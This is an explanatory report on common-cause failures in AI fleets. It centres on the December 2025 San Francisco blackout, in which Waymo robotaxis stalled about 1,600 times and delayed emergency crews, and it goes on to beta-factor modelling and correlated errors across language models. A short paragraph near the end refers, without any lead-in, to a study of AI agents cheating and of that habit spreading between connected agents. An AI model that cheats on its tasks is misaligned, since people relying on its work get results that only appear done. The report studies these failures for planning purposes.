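# How AI fleets behave in mass emergencies and sudden demand surges

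## What an AI fleet is, and why a crisis can stop many units at once

An AI fleet is a large number of machines or software agents that run the same centrally trained model under one operator. Each member is a unit, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery robot or a running copy of a chatbot. Fleets of driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the ones most people have seen. Passengers order robotaxis by phone, and thousands now work in the United States, China and the Middle East.

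The robotaxis of one company share a driving model, a map, a phone network, a booking system and a small staff of human helpers. This sharing normally keeps the service cheap and predictable, but in an earthquake, a flood or a citywide power cut it can stop many cars within the same hour. Human taxi drivers are less likely to stop all at once because they learned to drive from different teachers, disagree about what to do at a dead traffic light, and decide for themselves when to go home. Hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews during a crisis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

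### The parts of a fleet

The trained model is the software that turns readings from a car's cameras and other sensors into steering and braking. The company trains it centrally and installs the same copy in every car. Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, trains its model in two stages, according to its third-quarter results announcement, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026). Pre-training gives the model basic driving skill. Reinforcement learning then runs the model repeatedly through varied simulated traffic and adjusts its decisions according to the results, so that it can get past the limits of human driving data and cope with rare dangers. Every car can handle a rare danger that the simulation covered well, but all of them have the same gap if the simulation missed one.

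Cloud services, which are programs that the operator runs in distant data centres, handle bookings and send the cars new software and maps. Mapping usually comes before a launch. For example, WeRide, another Chinese company, began mapping the Madrid area ahead of its planned service there with Uber, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026). A map shows the city as it was when the survey cars drove through it, so after an earthquake it may be wrong for all the cars at once.

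Each car connects to these services by radio, normally over the public mobile-phone network. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American market, reports in *Advice, not control* that the median one-way delay between its cars and its helpers is about 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for helpers abroad. The car drives itself and can operate without the link for a while, but it needs the link to receive bookings, orders from headquarters and answers from helpers.

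Dispatch is the system that assigns units to requests and tells them where to go. It works well only when the number of cars suits the district. According to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, too few cars mean long waits and long drives to the pick-up point, and too many leave each car with too few trips. So an operator has good commercial reasons to size its fleet for normal demand. A demand surge is a sudden rise in requests far above that level. WeRide reports that its robotaxis in China average 21 trips a day each, and that the most one car has made in a day is 33. If 33 is close to the limit, a fleet running at full capacity could serve a little over 50% more trips than on a normal day. An evacuation order could increase requests by much more than that.

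In remote assistance, people at a distance answer a unit's questions or suggest a path, without driving it continuously. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a typical case, in which a car meets an odd pattern of traffic cones at a building site and sends a request to find out which lane they close. An agent looks at live pictures from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, rewinds them if necessary, and answers. In the hardest cases the agent proposes a path. The car's software can reject the advice. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests. A more experienced group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with police, collisions and towing, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Practice differs between companies. Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it from afar at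 up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The inquiry covered seven American operators, all of which refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

When the answer comes too late or the link is down, a car may enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, for when an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip. Companies told Markey's office that their cars typically do this by pulling over to the side of the road. The senator's staff noticed a weakness in this approach, which assumes that the car can reach the roadside without the guidance it failed to get. If the car needs that guidance to pull over, it may stop in the lane instead.

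The remaining parts are physical. Cars return to depots to charge, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 of them at a single site on an October afternoon. If a car stops and cannot resume by itself, a retrieval crew has to go and drive or tow it away. A disaster can cut power to the depot and block the roads the crew needs.

### Three routes to a fleet-wide failure

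Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail from one shared cause rather than from separate faults that happen to coincide. A crisis can cause such a failure in a fleet in at least three ways, and more than one can occur in the same crisis.

One event can put every unit in the same unfamiliar situation. If a driving model's training didn't cover wildfire smoke, floodwater or a district of dark traffic lights, every car running that model has the same gap. Human drivers would handle such a scene badly too, but in different ways, and some would get through. Identical software tends to respond to similar scenes in similar ways, so many cars may fail together. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Those encounters are normally spread across different cars and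 cities, but a disaster can make many cars in one area have them at the same time.

A shared service can also fail while every unit is in working order. When the card-payment network goes down, for example, all the tills in a shopping street stop taking cards. A robotaxi fleet depends on several shared services, including the phone network, the dispatch system and the map servers. Using a second phone company gives some protection, but less than it appears if both companies' masts share a power supply.

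A fleet can also fail when each unit behaves sensibly but the units together overwhelm something they share. After a small earthquake, for example, so many people phone home to check on their families that the calls jam the exchange. Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and, in some cases, to request confirmation from a human as a precaution. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, these requests arrived together and formed a backlog, as a Waymo representative told city officials according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, which is enough as long as few cars need help at the same moment.

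Developers often program automated vehicles to stop and call for support when the software is uncertain, as the safety specialist Philip Koopman pointed out in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. This is a defensible choice for one car, but Koopman worried about thousands of cars doing it. The cars also share the road, so each stopped car makes it harder for the others to leave and for a tow truck to arrive. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal these problems, because the car would stop, request support, get a quick answer and drive on.

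Language-model services, such as chatbots, are fleets in the same sense. One company runs many copies of one model, and software dispatches incoming requests among them. If a chemical leak leads thousands of people to ask about an obscure substance and the model is wrong about it, most of them may get the same wrong answer. If the login service breaks, nobody can reach any copy, and if the whole region asks within ten minutes, the service may run short of processors. Delivery robots are more like robotaxis because they also depend on a phone network and remote staff. Unlike a stalled chatbot, a stopped robot can block a ramp that someone in a wheelchair needs.

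### The average record and the worst day

Operators usually defend their fleets with crash statistics. In November 2026 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, put the safety record of its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). At the end of March that year, many Apollo Go cars had stopped abnormally in Wuhan, and the service had suspended commercial rides citywide. It had resumed in some areas after months of corrective work, and in November it was still running road tests in one district to prepare a return in stages, as 虎嗅网 reported. Li's figure could be exactly right despite the Wuhan stoppage, because crash statistics don't measure mass stoppages.

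A crash rate is an average over distance, and a stopped car covers no distance and hits nobody, so a whole fleet could stand still for an afternoon and hardly change the rate. Counting stops instead of crashes would help, but an average would still hide their timing. Two fleets of a thousand cars could each average one stuck car a day over a thousand days. In the first, one car gets stuck every day, each time in a different street. In the second, nothing goes wrong for 999 days, and then every car gets stuck on the same afternoon. A tow truck could handle the first fleet, but the second fleet's cars would fill the streets the truck has to use.

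Driving records also include too few emergencies to show reliably how a fleet will behave in one. Apollo Go had covered more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a news report on Baidu's quarterly results. That is an enormous sample of everyday driving, but a few years of service include only a handful of citywide emergencies. The everyday record is still some evidence, since a car that brakes well for pedestrians will probably do so during a blackout too, but it doesn't establish what happens when all the cars need the same staff, network or junction.

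### What uniform control offers

Central control also has advantages in a crisis that a human taxi trade could not easily copy. Most obviously, a driving model does not panic, rush off to family across town, slow down to stare at a fire, or get more reckless as the evening goes on.

The operator can also reach every unit with one instruction. Smart Cities Dive reported that, as the December 2025 blackout continued, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves. Nobody could expect a thousand independent drivers all to follow such an order, let alone schedule their departures to avoid jamming the roads.

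A correction also benefits the whole fleet, whereas what a human driver learns from a bad night mostly helps only that driver. Within days of the blackout, Waymo was updating its cars to recognise a large power failure and act more decisively in one, so that they would not overwhelm the remote staff again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025).

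However, not panicking helps only if the calm response is also the right one. An instruction reaches every unit only while the radio link works, and a mistaken instruction spreads as fast as a good one. The correction came after the failure and deals with power cuts, so whether it would help in an earthquake depends on how much an earthquake resembles a power cut.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, also reported a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. That target looks hard to meet, because the fleet grew by about 1,000 cars between February and October and would now have to double in about ten weeks.

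Pony AI counted 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Its total of about 4,100 self-driving vehicles also includes buses and street sweepers. Baidu did not publish a fleet total for Apollo Go with its third-quarter results. It said only that the service had reached 30 cities and had driven about 34 million kilometres in the quarter, as 杨 reported. If each car drove as far as a Waymo car did in February, that distance would take roughly 1,200 cars. This is a rough guess, and slower traffic or idle cars would raise the number.

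For emergency planning, the number of cars in one place matters more than the national total. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed a Bloomberg breakdown from around the start of September. Waymo had more than 500 cars in Phoenix, more than 900 in Los Angeles, where they covered about 310 square kilometres, and more than 1,200 in the San Francisco region, spread over some 860 square kilometres. The San Francisco cars made up around three in ten of Waymo's fleet, and a single regional disaster could leave all of them waiting for help from the same staff.

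## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's robotaxis stopped about 1,600 times for two minutes or more, sometimes in the way of fire crews, public transport and an ambulance. This is the best-documented mass stoppage of an AI fleet, mainly because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, asked Waymo and the city to account for it. Waymo answered in writing in January 2026, and the city did so in February. In March, the city's elected supervisors questioned the company in person.

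### From noon to 5 p.m.

At 1:04 p.m., an electrical arc inside a circuit-breaker compartment at the Mission Substation started a fire, according to *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent for the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). About 14,000 customers initially lost power for a sustained period, and the number rose to more than 120,000 at the peak. PG&E placed the peak at around 4 p.m., when it had to shut down equipment so that firefighters could work safely, according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*. The area of dark traffic lights therefore probably grew during the afternoon.

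In its written answer to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) said the first traffic signals went dark at noon, an hour before the fault that Exponent identified. The company did not explain the difference. It said that for the first few hours its cars had no notable trouble at dark intersections and kept carrying passengers.

The city's records show some trouble earlier than that. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to spend time moving it to make room for the crews behind them, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services. At about 2:30 p.m. someone called 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a Waymo stopped at a dark junction on Geary Boulevard, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell's *WTF happened to Waymo during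 the blackout?* (2025). Two cars out of hundreds don't refute Waymo's account. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the March hearing that problems with the fleet had begun "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported.

At about 3 p.m., two hours before the worst of the trouble, Waymo started calling some cars back to their depots. It explained in a footnote that its own facilities had lost power. Even so, at 4 p.m. its press office told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the cars were still serving the city and that staff were monitoring the situation, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's story. PG&E's forecasts may have encouraged Waymo to carry on, since Waymo later found that they had been too optimistic about when power would return.

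### From 5 p.m. to midnight

Around 5 p.m., close to sunset, requests for human confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and Waymo's remote staff took longer to answer. The cars wait for an answer before crossing, so some stood still at dark junctions on streets that were already congested.

At 5:14 p.m. the city sent an ambulance to a call near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and asked the company to move the car. They phoned again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance reached the call 40 minutes late.

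Meanwhile a fire had broken out in Chinatown. At 5:32 p.m. the city dispatched firefighters and sent robotaxi companies an electronic message telling them to avoid the area. It repeated the message five minutes later. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo fully blocking Grant Avenue held up another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. Mayor Daniel Lurie had given up on the normal channel by 5:46, when he texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire.

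Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. This stopped new bookings, but hundreds of cars may still have been on the road, and each had to finish its trip, find somewhere to park or drive to a depot through the jam. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the March hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations.

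Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Mawakana texted the mayor at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations were clear and that staff had cleared them before 7. That may be true of the places on the mayor's list, but it can't be true of the whole city, because residents were reporting Waymos in the way until just after 10 p.m. Waymo resumed service the next day except where the power was still out. Tow-truck operators told Axios that they had been towing its cars for hours before service resumed.

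### What the figures count

Most of the published numbers come from Waymo's written answer. Waymo counted 829 vehicles that drove in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Those vehicles had 1,593 stoppage events. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance, such as an answer from a remote agent. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, a person came to retrieve the car.

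Several accounts have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in its summary of the March hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and Local News Matters wrote that the blackout had made over 1,500 of the vehicles inoperable. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in San Francisco. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the outage zone, so some must have stopped more than once. The average was about 1.9 stops per car in the zone. We don't know how many different cars stopped, because a few may have stopped many times and others not at all.

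If over 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, at most 63 ended in retrieval. SFMTA rounded this up to "as many as 64", while SFCTA wrote "at least 63". Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the flow of traffic, so crews probably had to remove fewer from live lanes. But a car that drove on could have been stopped for two minutes or an hour.

Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Comparing the 1,593 stops with the 7,000 crossings doesn't give a failure rate, because the two counts overlap. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then drove through presumably counts as both a stoppage event and a successful crossing. Some of the stops also happened nowhere near a dark signal.

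The city used a different measure, the number of separate incidents reported. SFMTA found 42 involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted only reports that named a location, and it merged repeated calls about the same incident. Thirty-two came through 311 and seven through 911, the emergency line. The rest came from fire department leaders and the operators of Muni, the city's public transport service. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. SFMTA believes its staff recorded too few incidents because they put their main work ahead of paperwork. That is plausible, but the increase could also partly reflect people being out on jammed streets and readier than usual to complain.

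### The load on the emergency services

The stopped robotaxis took up the time of emergency workers who were already overloaded. San Francisco's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, though the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. The fire department had 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than usual, many of them for problems typical of a blackout, such as people trapped in lifts.

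Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, a third of the total, and most of it was spent on hold. The other 30 averaged under three and a half minutes, but some of them may have been short because busy dispatchers hung up before anyone answered. The city says that its staff spent a large majority of the time on hold.

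The hotline had already failed on a smaller scale six months before the blackout. During another emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

In seven of the 42 incidents, immobilised Waymos blocked Muni public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Muni's controllers described other cases verbally but did not write them down.

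The city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved stopped cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two. Carroll told the hearing that her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the company. She considered this untenable because it could delay help to people in mortal danger. Waymo's representatives agreed that first responders should not do this work.

In January, Waymo lawyer Jack Stoddard described the obstruction of emergency vehicles as a small number of stops "of short duration", according to CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) of a preliminary conference. The number was small, since the fire department's dispatch records identify only three incidents, but a 40-minute delay to an ambulance is not short. The city's later filing is better evidence of how long the delays lasted because it gives the times of the calls. The city did not report what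 happened to the patient.

### Why the cars stopped

Waymo attributes the problem to the backlog of confirmation requests. The company had introduced these requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Stoddard told the CPUC that Waymo had deliberately biased the cars towards requesting confirmation.

The timing supports this account. Waymo says the serious trouble began only when the requests piled up, whereas cars that could not handle dark signals should have failed in large numbers from the start. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on, which also fits, because delayed answers would produce this pattern. It is less clear why the requests rose so sharply at 5 p.m. By then the blackout had spread, night was falling and the junctions were disorderly, and any of these could have increased the driving software's uncertainty. The evidence also comes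 almost entirely from Waymo, which did not publish the number of requests or how long the cars waited for answers.

Philip Koopman, the safety specialist, accepted much the same explanation but blamed Waymo's management. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many robotaxis needing help at once, and said that it should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having problems. If the reports from around 2:30 p.m. were enough to act on, Waymo would have suspended service more than three hours earlier than it did. They may not have been enough, because two cars get stuck too often to justify a suspension each time. The loss of power at the depots at 3 p.m. was a much stronger warning.

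William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance. He told the *Chronicle* that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to drive without the extra check. His view suggests having the cars request fewer checks, rather than adding capacity to help them or shutting down earlier, as Koopman's view suggests. Riggs's remedy is cheaper, but it removes a precaution at junctions where other drivers may be behaving erratically.

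Many experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, because the blackout had disrupted phone networks. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The company mentioned no such problem in its blog post the next day or in its account to the CPUC. A complete loss of service seems unlikely, since the requests evidently reached Waymo's staff and Waymo could order its cars to pull over. Patchy service in some districts is still quite possible, and it would have made the backlog worse there. Logs of the cars' connections could resolve the question, but nobody has published them.

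The cars also got in each other's way. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed photographs of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymos had crowded the junction outside his flat. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, said that drivers will go round a single stalled car, but that several stacked up look dangerous. Handling requests for help from such a cluster in the order they arrive may not work, because one car may be unable to move until another has gone. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith pointed out that this is difficult for an operator whose systems treat each car as independent. Smith also speculated that companies in this industry are bad at sorting and assigning requests once there are more than staff can handle, which could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo has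 not released the data needed to test this.

These explanations are largely compatible. The backlog has the most evidence and was probably the main cause. Bad connections could have lengthened some waits, and each car that waited in a lane could have trapped others behind it. Koopman criticized the decision to keep the service running while this was happening.

The record contains no data from another driverless fleet for comparison. Tesla's representative told the CPUC that its passenger cars had kept running without interruption, but each had a human driver who could take over. Zoox, an Amazon company that was testing driverless cars in the city, asked for more time to answer.

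### The dispute over the data

Waymo objects to using the 1,593 stops as a measure of the trouble it caused. It told the CPUC that not all of them happened at dark traffic lights, and that some cars may have stopped because of erratic drivers, heavy congestion or routine events such as a crowded merge. It added that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it received. Waymo had raised this second objection in 2024, when the CPUC adopted the definition.

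The objection is partly reasonable, because a stop in a jam that would have formed anyway did little harm. But one of Waymo's examples is a car yielding behind another stationary vehicle, and that evening the stationary vehicle may well have been another Waymo. Subtracting the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday would be the obvious way to allow for routine ones, but Waymo did not supply that number.

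San Francisco complains that it cannot check any of this. Waymo reports its stoppages to the CPUC in detail but claims confidentiality for the reports, so the city does not know how long the stops lasted or where they happened. The cars stood still for a total of about 80 hours if the average stop lasted three minutes, and about 530 hours if it lasted 20. Location matters as much as duration, because a short stop outside a fire station may do more harm than a long one on a side street. SFMTA proposed that city staff and Waymo review the stops together to look for patterns, such as depots that are too close to critical services.

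At the January conference Waymo had treated even the total as a trade secret. The judge, Robert Mason, asked whether the total alone, such as 75 vehicles, would be confidential. Stoddard said yes, because a rival could combine it with a map of the dark signals to infer how intensively Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later the company voluntarily released the total but kept its claim over the rest. In February its lawyers argued that cities' interest in such data does not override passengers' privacy or a company's right to protect its secrets. Their filing is reproduced in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), part of the trade union's case against Waymo. The privacy argument is stronger for the exact time and place of each stop than for a table of durations, which need not identify anyone.

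### The March hearing and Waymo's fixes

The Board of Supervisors' land use committee held its hearing on 2 March 2026. It could not impose conditions on Waymo, because the state, not the city, regulates robotaxis. Waymo apologised for the disruption, and Cooper took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators the company had relative to its fleet. They did disclose that its roughly 70 remote assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who had called the hearing, asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco.

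Waymo has made two main technical changes. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so that managers can act sooner. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. An alert could have shortened that delay but not eliminated it, because someone would still have had to decide what to do, and cars already on the road would still have had to get off it.

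The second change, meant to reduce the number of requests, lets Waymo mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. When a car detects a single dark light, the signal may have failed or the car may have misread it. If the car has been sent information that the whole district has lost power, it has much less need to request help. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In its earlier answer to the CPUC, Waymo had claimed only that the marking reduces the number of requests, and it gave no figure.

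This should help a good deal if the backlog was the main cause, because it removes most of the requests instead of answering them faster. It depends on Waymo learning promptly where the power is out and on the cars receiving the message. It also covers only dark traffic lights, so a car that is unsure about a fallen power line or a collapsed wall would still have to request help.

For the hotline, Waymo said it had given its staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. Cooper also promised a line of communication that would stay open throughout large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The possibility of using companies such as DoorDash to send people out to stalled cars came up at the hearing. Waymo would not tell the supervisors when it would be able to respond faster.

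## Finding the causes that all units share

The San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's fleet by darkening traffic lights, disrupting phone service in places and leaving the company's own facilities without electricity. Waymo's later changes to its cars deal only with dark traffic lights, but the next crisis may involve floodwater, a wrong map or a faulty software file. Anyone preparing a fleet therefore needs to list everything the units have in common and work out, for each item, what would happen if it failed everywhere at once.

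### Listing what the units share

The list is easiest to build layer by layer, from the model down to the electricity at the depot.

| What the units share | If it fails everywhere at once |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts | Every car misjudges the same kind of scene in much the same way |
| Gaps in the training | Nothing happens until the missing situation arises, and then every car in the area may mishandle it |
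| Maps | Cars plan routes over a closed bridge, or stop where the street no longer matches the map |
| Configuration files, which hold settings such as no-go areas and weather limits | One wrong value changes how all the cars behave within minutes |
| Cloud region, a group of data centres that runs dispatch and other services | Cars get no new instructions, and staff may lose track of them |
| Mobile network | Cars cannot request help, and the operator cannot order them to park |
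| Depot power | Cars cannot charge, and over some hours the whole fleet runs low |

How fast each failure spreads matters as much as what it does. If a depot loses power, managers have hours to find another charging site. A bad configuration file may stop the fleet before anyone has read the first complaint, so only an automatic safeguard will be quick enough.

Layers that look separate may also depend on the same thing. Phone masts and depots both draw power from the electricity grid. If dispatch and the remote-assistance software run in one cloud region, an outage there, like those at Amazon's and Google's cloud services in 2025, could prevent the cars from requesting help and the staff from giving it. So the operator has to trace the suppliers behind each layer and behind the tools it would use to recover.

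An inventory of parts will miss shared causes that aren't parts, such as the weather. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), an American standard for reactor risk assessment requires analysts to consider whether similar components could fail together because of their service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, or maintenance. In a robotaxi fleet, the maintenance cause might be a depot that misaligns the sensors of every car it services. According to the handbook, there is no guidance on how to weigh these four factors, so the groupings in the commission's own risk models rest largely on their developers' experience.

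### The beta-factor model

A list of shared causes doesn't show how much they matter. The simplest way to put a number on them is the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear plants. It divides each unit's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The (1 − β)λ part covers failures that affect one unit alone, and the βλ part covers failures that affect every unit at once. So β is the fraction of a unit's failures that it shares with all the others.

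In an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each car fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If all the failures were independent, the fleet would average 0.1 failures an hour, or one every ten hours, and a small crew could keep up. If β is 5%, single-car failures average 0.95 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.095 an hour. Common failures occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 an hour, or once in 200,000 hours (about 23 years). Each one stops all 1,000 cars, so common failures add an average of 0.005 car failures an hour, and the total is still 0.1.

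Over those 23 years, each version of the fleet has about 20,000 failures. If failures are independent, they all happen one at a time, but if β is 5%, about 19,000 happen one at a time and the other 1,000 happen at once. A few years without a common failure wouldn't show which kind of fleet an operator has, because a fleet with a β of 5% has about an 80% chance of getting through its first five years without one.

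The rate of whole-fleet stoppages, βλ, doesn't depend on the number of cars. If the fleet grows from 1,000 to 20,000 cars, a stoppage still happens about once in 23 years, but it affects 20 times as many cars. Ordinary engineering progress may not lower the rate either. If engineers eliminate half of the single-car failures, λ falls by almost half and β rises to about 9.5%, because the failures that all cars share now make up more of a smaller total. The fleet's record looks nearly twice as good, but the whole fleet still stops about once in 23 years.

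Nothing supports 5% in particular. The real figure for identical software could be much higher, since every copy has the same programming faults. The model is also crude, because it assumes that either one unit fails or all of them do. A blackout in San Francisco doesn't cut power in Phoenix, and most real events would affect more than one unit but not all. For this reason, American nuclear operators have mostly moved to more detailed models, although the NRC still considers the beta factor useful when data are scarce.

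The regulator itself uses the alpha-factor model, in which each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events that involve a given number of components. A group of three pumps needs three such numbers. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need 1,000, and most would have no recorded events behind them, so an operator would have to group failures into broad classes such as "one car", "a district" and "a city".

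Even a correct count of failures doesn't show where they are. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) points out that two systems with the same number of broken components can differ greatly in how close they are to collapse, depending on which components broke. For example, forty stopped cars may block the approach to a hospital if they are all on it, but they are only a nuisance if each is on a different side street.

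### Do shared models make the same mistakes?

The beta-factor model assumes that common failures happen but doesn't explain why. One reason to expect them from shared training comes from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who in 2021 formalised the idea of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Suppose several employers score job applicants. A shared scoring rule may be more accurate than any one employer's noisy judgement, so each employer has good reason to adopt it. But then they all reject the same good applicant, whom one of them might have hired if they had judged independently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises this result, that the employers' sensible choices can leave society worse off. Similarly, when one car in a robotaxi fleet can't get through a junction, the next car to arrive probably can't either.

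Language models provide the best measurements, because researchers can put the same thousands of questions to hundreds of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

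Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An operator that buys from two suppliers for safety might therefore get two models that are nearly the same.

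Copies of a single model are more alike still. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model bet on which of two answers was true. They measured ρ, the correlation between the copies' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. They then converted it into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

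N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of copies. With ρ at 0.70, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows, and even a thousand copies give about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70.2%. When Begin and colleagues compared models from four different families, ρ fell to 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

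Part of the cause appears to be a late stage of training, in which developers tune a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80. But the models were small by current standards, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, on which errors may be unusually similar.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) offers weaker evidence. It found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so the errors would correlate even if the forecasts were unrelated.

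A serious objection to this whole line of research is that models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added the difficulty of each question to the statistical model, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own results. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, even these closely related models appeared unrelated, because any question that all of them failed counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added more varied models. They could not determine which reading of the data was right.

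The dispute matters little for the size of a fleet's failure. A thousand cars that cannot cope with a flooded junction will block the same streets whether the junction is hard for every driving model or only for theirs. But the dispute matters a good deal for the remedy, because if the junction is hard for every model, a second model won't help, and the operator should keep its cars away from such places.

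Vaid studied cheating, and other bad habits may not spread as easily in a crisis. But the result means that β can rise with the number of connections between units, rather than being fixed by the model. The list of shared causes for a fleet of agents should therefore include their message channels and any shared memory. Robotaxis are less exposed as long as they learn only through central training.

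### Robotaxis in floodwater

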